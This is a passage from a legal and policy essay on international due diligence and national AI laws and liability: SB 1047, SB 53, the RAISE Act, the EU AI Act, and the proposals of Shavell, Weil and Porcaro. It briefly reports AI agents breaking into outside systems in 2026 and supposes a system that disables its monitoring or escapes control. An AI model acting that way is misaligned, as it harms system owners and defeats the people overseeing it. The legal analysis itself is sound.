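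Many of the worrying cases fall between these two. Suppose an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with little supervision, controls a dam. It opens the gates at the wrong time and floods a town in the next country. The flood is physical, but the agent's instructions caused it, not any physical property of the software. A court could reasonably treat the dam and its controls as a single hazardous activity. This would be harder if the agent ran in a third country and reached the controls over the internet, because the only activity in that country would be running a program.

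The Commission's distinction between weapons that explode in storage and weapons that a state fires is also useful for AI. Using an AI system to attack a power station is more like firing a weapon, whereas an attack that the system carries out against its developer's wishes is closer to an explosion in storage.

The 2001 articles cover only physical consequences, but customary law is not necessarily limited in the same way. However, the International Court of Justice has described the customary duty as concerning the environment, so it might cover the flooded town but would not cover a stolen database. Sulyok argues that the duty rests on a wider principle, because the Court applied it to mines in the Corfu Channel case. On that view, a state might also be responsible for letting an AI company violate another state's rights, even if the company did no physical damage.

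One question in the Commission's new project on due diligence is whether custom includes such a general duty. In September 2025 Penelope Ridings, the United Nations special rapporteur on the topic, asked government lawyers which rights of other states would trigger such a duty. The announcement of a lecture by Ridings raises the broader possibility that the climate opinion could lead to a duty not to harm other states' "rights and interests".

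The duty would be far wider if it protected states' interests as well as their rights. A state has a right to run its own elections, but only an interest in keeping its translators employed. If the duty protected every interest, a state could complain whenever a foreign AI product put its citizens out of work.

Oyarzábal told the Commission in July 2026 that several governments had argued in the climate proceedings for a due diligence duty that extends beyond the environment and does not require a risk of significant harm. He warned against simply copying the environmental rules into general international law, because this could distort them. The International Law Association, a private body of lawyers, had already abandoned its study of due diligence because it lacked a workable way to compare different fields.

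### What states accept in cyberspace

The debate about cyberspace is the nearest test of whether states accept such a duty outside environmental law. In 2015 a group of government experts at the United Nations agreed on a voluntary norm that states should not knowingly let anyone use their territory to commit internationally wrongful acts with information and communications technology. The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR (2023), found that governments disagree about whether the norm is only an expectation or an obligation with legal consequences.

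According to UNIDIR's *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), a second group of experts explained in 2021 that the norm applies when a state is aware that a wrongful act is under way from or through its territory, or when somebody has notified it in good faith. The state should then take reasonable and feasible steps to detect, investigate and stop the act, but it does not have to monitor everything on its networks. One government's position paper in the Cyber Policy Portal, an online database, says that states lack a clear shared understanding of when the duty covers a state that should have known about an act but did not, and of how much prevention the duty requires.

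This norm would be of little use before an AI accident, because it applies to wrongful acts already under way. It also requires that somebody is committing such an act. If an AI agent breaks into a foreign computer and its developer never intended this, perhaps nobody has committed an *internationally* wrongful act, which normally means a breach by a state.

Governments do not seem close to agreement on due diligence in cyber security. Digital Watch reports that the European Union, Switzerland, Canada and others were disappointed that a draft text in UN talks did not adequately reflect the discussions of due diligence. EU Cyber Direct's *Due Diligence* describes differences between European and Chinese views. These disputes are evidence against a binding general duty, but weaker evidence against a duty to prevent physical damage. A government might deny that it must police every hacker and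 still accept that it may not ignore a known danger to its neighbour's dam.

Due diligence is in one respect easier to apply to advanced AI than to hacking. UNIDIR explains that it depends in practice on whether a state has power over the source of a risk and knows of or anticipates the risk. A hacker may be anonymous and may only be routing an attack through a country's networks. A large AI developer has offices, staff and data centres, so its government can find it, inspect it and order it to stop.

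### When the danger from AI becomes foreseeable

Sulyok notes that scholars rely on high-confidence statements about sudden termination from the UN's panel of climate scientists to argue that the dangers of solar geoengineering are foreseeable. The closest equivalent for AI is the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, in which an international group of experts reviewed the evidence for governments. A government that supported the report could hardly claim that it had not been warned of the risks described there. But if experts disagree about a risk, their report can establish only that the risk is uncertain. It would then be easier for a complaining state to seek an investigation than a ban.

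Developers' own findings may be more specific. If a company finds in testing that its system can break into protected networks, the government responsible for that company could have asked for the results. Oyarzábal thinks what a state ought to have known depends partly on its technological capability. A government with its own AI testing institute should therefore know more than one without any specialists. A court would still need to examine a company's claims carefully, because the company might exaggerate its system's abilities to impress customers or understate them to avoid regulation.

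Actual incidents are better evidence than predictions. During 2026, AI agents entered outside computer systems without permission. One incident crossed a border and involved a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. These incidents have the same legal importance as the cracked nozzles that the American nuclear regulator learned about before it questioned the Davis-Besse plant, because every government with a similar developer now has warning that this kind of failure can happen. Such a government can no longer plausibly claim that unauthorised entry by an AI agent is unforeseeable.

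The Medicare case also shows that such incidents fit the harm prevention duty poorly. An agent that enters a health insurance portal may invade people's privacy without causing physical damage. If so, neither the 2001 articles nor a duty confined to the environment would apply. Australia would have to rely on the wider duty from the Corfu Channel case and prove that the other government knew or should have known of the danger. Australia could strengthen any future claim by formally notifying that government, which could not then deny having been warned.

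| What an AI system might do | Evidence of the danger | Fit with the harm prevention duty |
|---|---|---|
| Enter a foreign computer system and read private files | Agents have already entered outside systems | Poor, because there may be no physical damage |
| Open a foreign dam or shut down a power station | Agents can enter outside systems, and engineers understand what could follow | Good, if the duty covers physical damage that software causes |
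| Escape human control and threaten humanity | Theoretical arguments and laboratory tests, which experts interpret differently | Good as to severity, but the risk is hard to prove |

The best-documented danger is therefore the hardest to bring within the duty. A claim about dams or power stations would be more likely to succeed, because the harm would be physical and a judge could follow each step towards it. The 2026 incidents are much weaker evidence of a risk of extinction, because an agent that can get into a website may still be easy to switch off.

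### What diligence could require

Suppose a company in State E is developing AI agents that find weaknesses in computer networks. State E could require the company to test whether the agents stay within their instructions before connecting them to the internet, and could have outside experts check the results. This would be the counterpart of an environmental impact assessment. A licence could require the company to keep test agents on isolated machines, and allow a regulator to suspend the work if any escaped. The company would have to record what its agents did and report any escape. If an agent entered a hospital's computers in another country, State E would notify that country at once so that the hospital could protect itself.

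Similar measures already exist for other dangers. In the natural disaster case that Druzin and colleagues cite, the European Court of Human Rights wrote that states must regulate the licensing, operation, security and supervision of dangerous activities. The UN human rights office has also reported on states' duties over AI. According to CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle*, the office wants states to check AI systems systematically for human rights risks, from design to operation, especially in high-risk public and military uses.

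In 2021, the UN experts declined to demand that governments monitor everybody's internet traffic. A government could supervise AI developers without such monitoring, just as it can inspect chemical plants without searching people's homes.

Notification is more difficult because an AI agent can reach computers almost anywhere, whereas a reactor's neighbours are easy to identify. State E could publish its general findings and send the details of a particular weakness only to the countries affected, since publishing those details would help attackers. It is unclear how much care State E would owe. The 2025 climate opinion called the standard of due diligence "stringent", but the United Nations rapporteur has pointed out that the Court did not explain what this adds to an ordinary standard.

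The Council of Europe, an organisation of European states concerned with human rights, adopted a Framework Convention on AI on 17 May 2024 that includes some related duties. Druzin and colleagues describe it as the first legally binding international treaty on the risks of AI. It can bind its parties only once it is in force.

Article 4 of the convention requires states to adopt or maintain measures that keep activities throughout the life of an AI system consistent with their human rights obligations. Under article 16, a state must also assess whether it needs a moratorium or ban on uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A state could break this duty by never making the assessment, even if AI had harmed nobody. But each state decides for itself which uses are incompatible. The drafters also deliberately kept the convention's principles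 general, and the text does not specifically address the risk of extinction.

### Objections from state practice and science

A sceptic might cite the convention as evidence against a customary duty. Governments could have required specific precautions against catastrophic AI risks and chose not to, perhaps because they thought custom required nothing more. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive. States often make treaties about matters custom already covers, and a government may accept a duty without wanting to spell it out.

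Customary law can also cover new technologies without a new rule for each one. The duty that began with fumes from a smelter now applies to greenhouse gas emissions, and it could also apply to an AI system that caused a chemical spill. Extending it to software that harmed only data or markets would be a bigger change and would need evidence that states accept it. Sulyok's point about solar geoengineering applies to AI too, because only a few countries have leading AI developers while nearly all are exposed to the risks. A court that looked only at the practice of those few countries would let them decide how much risk every other country had to accept.

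Scientific disagreement also makes it hard to identify what a careful government should have done. State B's ministry could have replaced the faulty filters at its laboratory. Developers of advanced AI have no equally dependable repair, and Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that it may not be technically possible to ensure that such systems respect human life. A court could find a government careless for ignoring test results or never asking for them, but it would find it much harder to name the measure that would have made the system safe. If no such measure exists and the possible harm is irreversible, the only effective precaution may be not to build the system, which amounts to the ban that Sulyok considered for solar geoengineering. A judge would need far stronger evidence to order such a ban than to order an investigation.

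## National AI laws: penalties before harm or compensation after it

The customary duty to prevent harm leaves governments to work out which precautions AI developers should take. A national legislature can specify which companies are covered, what steps they must take and the fine for skipping them. It also has to decide whether to penalise carelessness that has hurt nobody, or wait until an accident happens and make the company pay compensation. In 2024 California's legislature drafted a bill with large penalties for violations that had not caused harm, then cut most of them back.

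### California's SB 1047

Both houses of the California Legislature passed the final version of state senator Scott Wiener's AI bill, *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), in August 2024. It applied mainly to models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million of computing power to train. The bill required their developers to take reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

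Most of these duties applied before any accident. Before training a model, the developer had to protect it against theft, make sure it could shut the model down completely, and write a safety and security protocol explaining how it would test for dangerous abilities. Before releasing the model, it had to assess the danger and take reasonable care to install safeguards. It could not release the model if there was an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Outside auditors would check compliance every year from 2026.

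Developers also had to tell the state's Attorney General within 72 hours about any incident that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. A developer might have to report the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) even if nobody had misused them yet.

A developer could therefore break the law even if its model worked perfectly. The dispute was over what the state could do in response. In June 2024, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024), the Attorney General could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, and up to 30% for later violations. In the committee's summary, damages and shutdown orders were available only in response to harm or an imminent threat to public safety, but the penalties had no such condition. A company that spent $200 million on a model, excluding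 labour, and skipped its safety tests might have owed up to $20 million even if no one was injured.

### Anthropic's objection and the veto

In July, the AI company Anthropic (2024) told the Assembly's appropriations committee that it would support the bill only with major changes. It agreed that the dangers were serious and that companies had too little incentive to manage them. But it objected to "broad pre-harm enforcement", meaning the state's power to sue for large penalties over the quality of a company's precautions before any harm had occurred.

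Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked. Its leaders had spent months drafting the company's safety policy, and found many ambiguities the first time they applied it to a product. Anthropic thought a new state agency with no experience of building such models might be wrong about what prevents a catastrophe, and that detailed rules could then lock the industry into poor practices.

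Under Anthropic's alternative, each company would have to publish a safety protocol but could decide what went into it. If defects in the protocol materially contributed to a catastrophe, the company would share liability, even if someone else had misused the model. Anthropic still wanted the state to be able to act before harm if a company had not written, published or implemented a protocol, if it had made materially false statements about one, or if there was an imminent risk of catastrophe. If a company faithfully followed a bad protocol, the state would usually have had to wait for a catastrophe before acting against it.

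The letter recommended this approach partly because people who doubted the risk could choose not to guard against it, "at their own peril". This is a weak argument for a law about catastrophes, because a company that wrongly dismissed the danger would lose its money, but people who had no part in the decision could lose their lives.

Wiener amended the bill in August. Nathan Calvin, who worked for one of the bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, explains in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that developers would now face civil penalties only for violations that caused harm or created an imminent risk. The amendments also removed the proposed Frontier Model Division, which Anthropic had criticised, and moved some of its work to an existing agency. They replaced the requirement for "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe with a requirement for "reasonable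 care". This brought the duty closer to an obligation of conduct, because a developer could take reasonable care and still be unable to give any assurance about a system that nobody fully understood.

The Attorney General could still ask a court for an injunction before any harm occurred. Calvin points out that California courts grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury, a standard he calls high but reachable. A judge might therefore have ordered a careless company to run its tests, but could not have imposed the main penalty for skipping them unless the danger was imminent. The American nuclear regulator usually took a similar approach to fines, although it made an exception for Davis-Besse.

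The amendments to SB 1047 left injunctions, audits and penalties for imminent danger in place. *California SB 1047*, a critical commentary in Tech Policy Press, therefore overstates the change when it says Wiener was forced to "effectively erase" the bill's enforcement. But the amendments did remove the threat most likely to influence a company that thought a catastrophe was remote.

Anthropic became more favourable to the bill. In a letter to the governor on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) concluded that the benefits probably outweighed the drawbacks, though it was not certain. It still worried that the state could use pre-harm injunctions too broadly.

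Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that a threshold based on a model's size and cost would miss smaller models that might be just as dangerous, and would impose strict standards on large models even when people used them for harmless tasks. The veto is poor evidence that California rejected enforcement before harm, because Newsom agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and wanted clear and enforceable consequences for bad actors.

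### Duties to publish and duties to be safe

Newsom signed another of Wiener's bills, SB 53, exactly a year after the veto. New York has since passed the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois has passed SB 315. The European Union's AI Act also covers the most powerful models.

SB 53 mostly requires disclosure. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists four main duties: publishing a safety framework, publishing a report before releasing a new model, sending assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's emergency services office, and reporting critical safety incidents. Large developers must also implement their frameworks, according to the official digest reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). The Act also protects employees who report a specific and substantial danger to the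 public, even if no accident has happened yet.

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* penalizes large developers that fail to publish or send a required document, make prohibited statements, fail to report an incident, or fail to follow their own framework. None of these breaches requires proof that the model injured anyone. Only the Attorney General can sue, and the penalty is up to $1 million per violation.

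Suppose a company's framework promises that outside experts will test each new model for hacking ability. If the company releases a model without these tests, it violates SB 53 that day, even if no hacking ever results. A competitor that never promised outside tests would not break this part of the law by skipping them. SB 53 makes companies keep their safety promises but leaves them a lot of control over what they promise. This is close to what Anthropic proposed in 2024, and Anthropic endorsed SB 53 because the bill relied on disclosure instead of technical mandates.

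The legislature also weakened SB 53 before passing it. An earlier version would have required independent audits from 2030. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and made some kinds of incident reportable only if they result in harm. Under the final Act, for example, a developer must report the theft of a model's weights only if it leads to death or injury. This is a serious gap in a law meant to prevent catastrophes, because it lets some near misses go unreported.

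New York's RAISE Act resembles SB 53. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Act has not yet taken effect.

The EU's AI Act goes further because it requires companies to make models safer as well as to publish and report. It applies stricter rules to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of SB 1047's threshold. Under article 55, the company must evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. A company that found a serious risk and did nothing about it could break the duty to mitigate even if it had published everything it knew.

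These duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not fine companies for breaking them until 2 August 2026. Models released before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require measures to reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

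| Law | What counts as a breach | Must harm have happened? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 as passed (vetoed) | Failing to take reasonable care, carry out tests, follow a safety protocol or report incidents | For the main penalty, yes, unless the danger was imminent; for an injunction, no | 10% of the cost of the computing used for training, then 30% |
| SB 53 | Failing to publish documents, report incidents or follow one's own framework; making prohibited statements | No, although some incidents are reportable only if they cause harm | $1 million per violation |
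| RAISE Act | Failing to publish a framework, follow it or report incidents | No | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | Failing to evaluate the model, reduce its risks, secure it or report serious incidents | No, although an incident generally counts as serious only if it causes harm | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Most breaches of the American laws are as easy to prove as a missed safety test at a reactor. The European duty to mitigate risk is closer to the international duty of due diligence, and it will be similarly hard to decide how much care was enough.

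### Shavell's four factors

The American economist Steven Shavell set out a way to choose between regulation and liability in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). He assumed that companies take a precaution if it costs less than the penalty or compensation they expect to avoid. On that assumption, a state can improve safety with rules that apply before harm or with the threat of lawsuits afterwards, and which works better depends on four factors.

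1. **Knowledge.** If companies understand the risks and the possible precautions better than the regulator does, liability lets them use what they know. A regulator with worse information may demand too much or too little.
2. **Ability to pay.** Liability deters less if the harm could exceed everything the company owns.
3. **The chance of escaping suit.** Liability also deters less if victims may not discover who harmed them, or if the harm appears after the company has closed.
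4. **Administrative cost.** A liability system spends most of its money after accidents, whereas a regulator has to inspect companies that would never have caused one.

The first and last factors usually favour liability, and the other two favour regulation. Shavell did not expect either to be enough for every danger, and thought societies would often do best to use both.

For a catastrophe caused by AI, ability to pay matters most. Suppose a company worth $100 billion runs a system with a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a $10 trillion loss. The expected loss to everyone is:

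1 in 1,000 × $10 trillion = $10 billion a year

But the company cannot pay more than it has, so its expected liability is only:

1 in 1,000 × $100 billion = $0.1 billion a year

The company bears 1% of the risk it creates. A precaution that cost $1 billion a year and halved the chance of catastrophe would save the world an expected $5 billion a year but reduce the company's expected liability by only $50 million. A company that cared only about money would skip the precaution and save a net $950 million a year. Its owners would also have no financial reason to care whether the catastrophe cost $200 billion or $10 trillion, since they would lose everything either way.

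Real executives may be more careful than this, because they could die in the catastrophe themselves and do not want to be responsible for it. But a government that relies on these motives is not relying on liability.

A fine imposed before harm can be far smaller than the harm and still change the company's decision. If inspectors had a 50% chance of discovering that the company had skipped the precaution, any fine above $1.9 billion would make the expected fine larger than the $950 million saved. A company worth $100 billion could pay a fine of that size, but not the $10 trillion in compensation.

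This argument works only if the fine is large enough. SB 53's maximum of $1 million would barely affect the calculation. In this example, even the weak threat of a lawsuit after the catastrophe is a stronger incentive than one maximum penalty, because skipping the precaution adds $50 million of expected liability. If the company had a yearly turnover of $70 billion, the EU's 3% limit would be $2.1 billion, just enough to make the precaution worthwhile. An order to stop running the system could also be effective without any fine.

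The chance of escaping suit supports the same conclusion. According to Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, OpenAI took nearly a week to realise that its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. The victims of a less visible attack might never find out whose agents were responsible. If victims could trace only half of such attacks, the expected liability would halve. SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care that people could attribute a model's actions to it, which would help both liability and regulation work.

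Administrative cost is a weaker argument for liability here than in an industry with many small firms, such as bicycle repair, because few companies can afford to train the largest models. If twenty companies each spent $5 million a year on audits, they would spend $100 million in total, or 1% of the expected loss from the single company in the example. Applying the same rules to thousands of small developers would be harder to justify.

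### What regulators do not know

Shavell's first factor, knowledge, is the best reason to prefer liability. A developer can watch its model during training, run experiments that outsiders cannot, and change its safeguards the same week, while a regulator may take a year to change a rule. Suppose a state requires every developer to test models with a fixed list of 500 dangerous questions. A developer could pass by training its model to refuse those questions, and might have little money or time left for tests that would reveal a new danger. If it expected to pay for any disaster its model caused, it would have more reason to look for dangers not on the list.

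This is a good argument against detailed technical rules, but a weaker one against enforcement before harm. SB 1047 left most details of the protocol to developers and held them to a standard of reasonable care. To decide whether a company had met it, a court could compare the company's protocol with those of companies with similar models. If competitors improved their protocols, the standard could rise without a new law.

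Liability for carelessness also requires a judge to know much of what regulators were assumed to be unable to work out. Under Anthropic's July proposal, a court would have to decide after a catastrophe, with hindsight, whether a company's protocol had fallen short of best practice and whether this had contributed to the catastrophe.

The knowledge gap can also shrink. Governments can learn what companies know from risk assessments and incident reports, like those that SB 53 requires. Anthropic itself expected that detailed rules might make more sense once best practice was better established, perhaps in as little as two or three years from August 2024. The earlier of those dates has passed. Even if developers do not yet agree on what works, the argument that it is too early to regulate can only justify a temporary delay.

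Until they agree, a state could regulate in proportion to what it knows. It can confidently require companies to keep records, protect their models from theft and carry out the tests they promise. It has less reason to prescribe a particular method for training safe models, because nobody has shown that any method is reliable.

### Weil's proposal: charge for the catastrophe in smaller cases

The American law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed a way to keep using liability even when a company could not pay for a catastrophe. If an AI system causes a modest accident that could have been much worse, he would let courts award punitive damages, or money beyond the victim's losses, to reflect the risk of a catastrophe too large for anyone to insure. The company would then pay for that risk while it still had money and the courts still functioned.

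In the earlier example, the company's own wealth covers $100 billion of the $10 trillion loss. The expected loss that it could not pay is:

1 in 1,000 × ($10 trillion − $100 billion) = $9.9 billion a year

To make the company bear this amount, courts would divide it by the number of smaller accidents they expected in a year.

| Smaller accidents of the same kind | Punitive damages needed for each | Could the company pay? |
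|---|---|---|
| One a year | $9.9 billion | Yes |
| One every ten years | $99 billion | Barely |
| One every hundred years | $990 billion | No |

On these figures, the proposal can replace the missing incentive only if smaller accidents happen at least about once every ten years. If they are rarer, the damages needed again exceed the company's wealth.

The smaller accidents must also have the same causes as the catastrophe. Suppose a company's agents sometimes delete customers' files and might one day disable a power grid. If both happen because the agents ignore instructions, having to pay damages for the deleted files encourages the company to fix that cause. But the company might instead give its customers better backups, which would prevent the small claims without making the power grid any safer.

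Courts would also need an estimate of the chance of catastrophe, which could be as hard to obtain as it was for the collider. After an accident, though, they would have some evidence about how the system fails, which the collider's critics never had.

American law is a further obstacle. Courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and Weil would have to drop this requirement to cover companies that were merely running a dangerous system. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court also wrote that few awards far above nine times the victim's compensation would satisfy the Constitution. If a smaller accident caused $50 million of damage, punitive damages of $9.9 billion would be 198 times the compensation. *TXO v. Alliance* (1993) partly supports Weil. The Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages for a loss of $19,000, and several justices considered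 the much larger harm that could have happened. But TXO had acted in bad faith, and a court might not apply the decision to a company that had not.

### Strict liability for AI

Weil also supports strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. American courts already apply it to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting with dynamite, where a serious risk remains despite every reasonable precaution.

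Strict liability covers the decision to build an AI system at all, which negligence law tends to overlook. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* gives the example of a driver who runs someone over in a large car. A court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk, but not whether it was reasonable to own such a large car or make the trip. Similarly, a court might ask whether a company tested its AI system properly, but not whether anyone should have built it. Under strict liability, the company has to count the expected harm as a cost of building the system. Weil accepts that courts would have to extend existing law significantly to treat AI development this way.

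Keith Porcaro, who teaches law at Duke University, made a similar proposal in July 2026 after the Hugging Face breach. He would treat advanced AI as an ultrahazardous activity because its risk to digital infrastructure can't be fully removed. The company hosting a model and the customer using it might be jointly and severally liable, so a victim could collect the full amount from either. Porcaro thinks this approach would spare judges and juries from using cutting-edge research to work out what reasonable care required.

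His proposal suits the incidents that prompted it. If an agent broke into a hospital's computers, the hospital would have to prove only who was responsible for the agent and what the intrusion had cost. It would not have to find out how the developer had isolated its test machines. But courts have traditionally applied the doctrine to injuries and damaged property, and Porcaro concedes that they might not extend it to stolen data or financial loss. A state legislature could remove that doubt by passing a statute.

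Strict liability does not increase the amount a company can pay, however. In the $10 trillion example, the company's expected liability is $0.1 billion a year whether or not the victims have to prove carelessness. If a hosting company worth $1 trillion were also liable, the two together could pay $1.1 trillion, and their combined expected liability would be $1.1 billion a year, eleven times as much as before but still only 11% of the expected loss. Porcaro acknowledges that his proposal will not relieve anxiety about existential risk.

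Weil also recommends that governments require developers to carry insurance. Developers would then pay part of the cost before any harm occurred, through annual premiums, and an insurer might refuse to cover a system that had not passed good tests. But no insurer could pay out $10 trillion, so the largest losses would stay uninsured.

### If no smaller accident comes first

Weil's punitive damages depend on earlier accidents that leave somebody able to sue. Suppose an AI system follows its instructions for years, spreads through the world's power grids, and then fails everywhere in one night. Nobody was harmed before that night, so there is no earlier claim to which a court could add punitive damages. The company never expected such a claim, so the proposal would not have made it more careful either. Strict liability would let the survivors sue after the failure, but the company would be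 bankrupt.

There might still have been warnings. Perhaps the system tried to disable its monitoring during a test, and an engineer stopped it before it left the building. That near miss may reveal more about the danger than a small accident at a customer's office. But because it injured nobody, nobody could claim damages for it, even under strict liability. A public authority could respond if the law required the company to report the test and gave the authority power to demand changes.

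The 2026 intrusions are some evidence that smaller harms may come before larger ones, at least for AI agents that break into computer systems. Porcaro counted at least four breaches linked to the OpenAI tests by late July and described the known loss of data as "fairly benign", since it consisted of answers to a test of hacking skill. Even under strict liability, ordinary compensation for such a loss would be small and would give developers little reason to prevent something much worse. Punitive damages of the kind Weil proposes could give them a stronger reason.

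Other dangers may provide no such sequence. A model might help a terrorist make a biological weapon on the first attempt, and its earlier mistakes in writing computer code would be little evidence of that risk. For such dangers, liability can still compensate some victims from whatever money the company has left, but rules that apply before harm must provide most of the pressure to take precautions. Their penalties need to be large enough to influence a company that believes the disaster will never happen.
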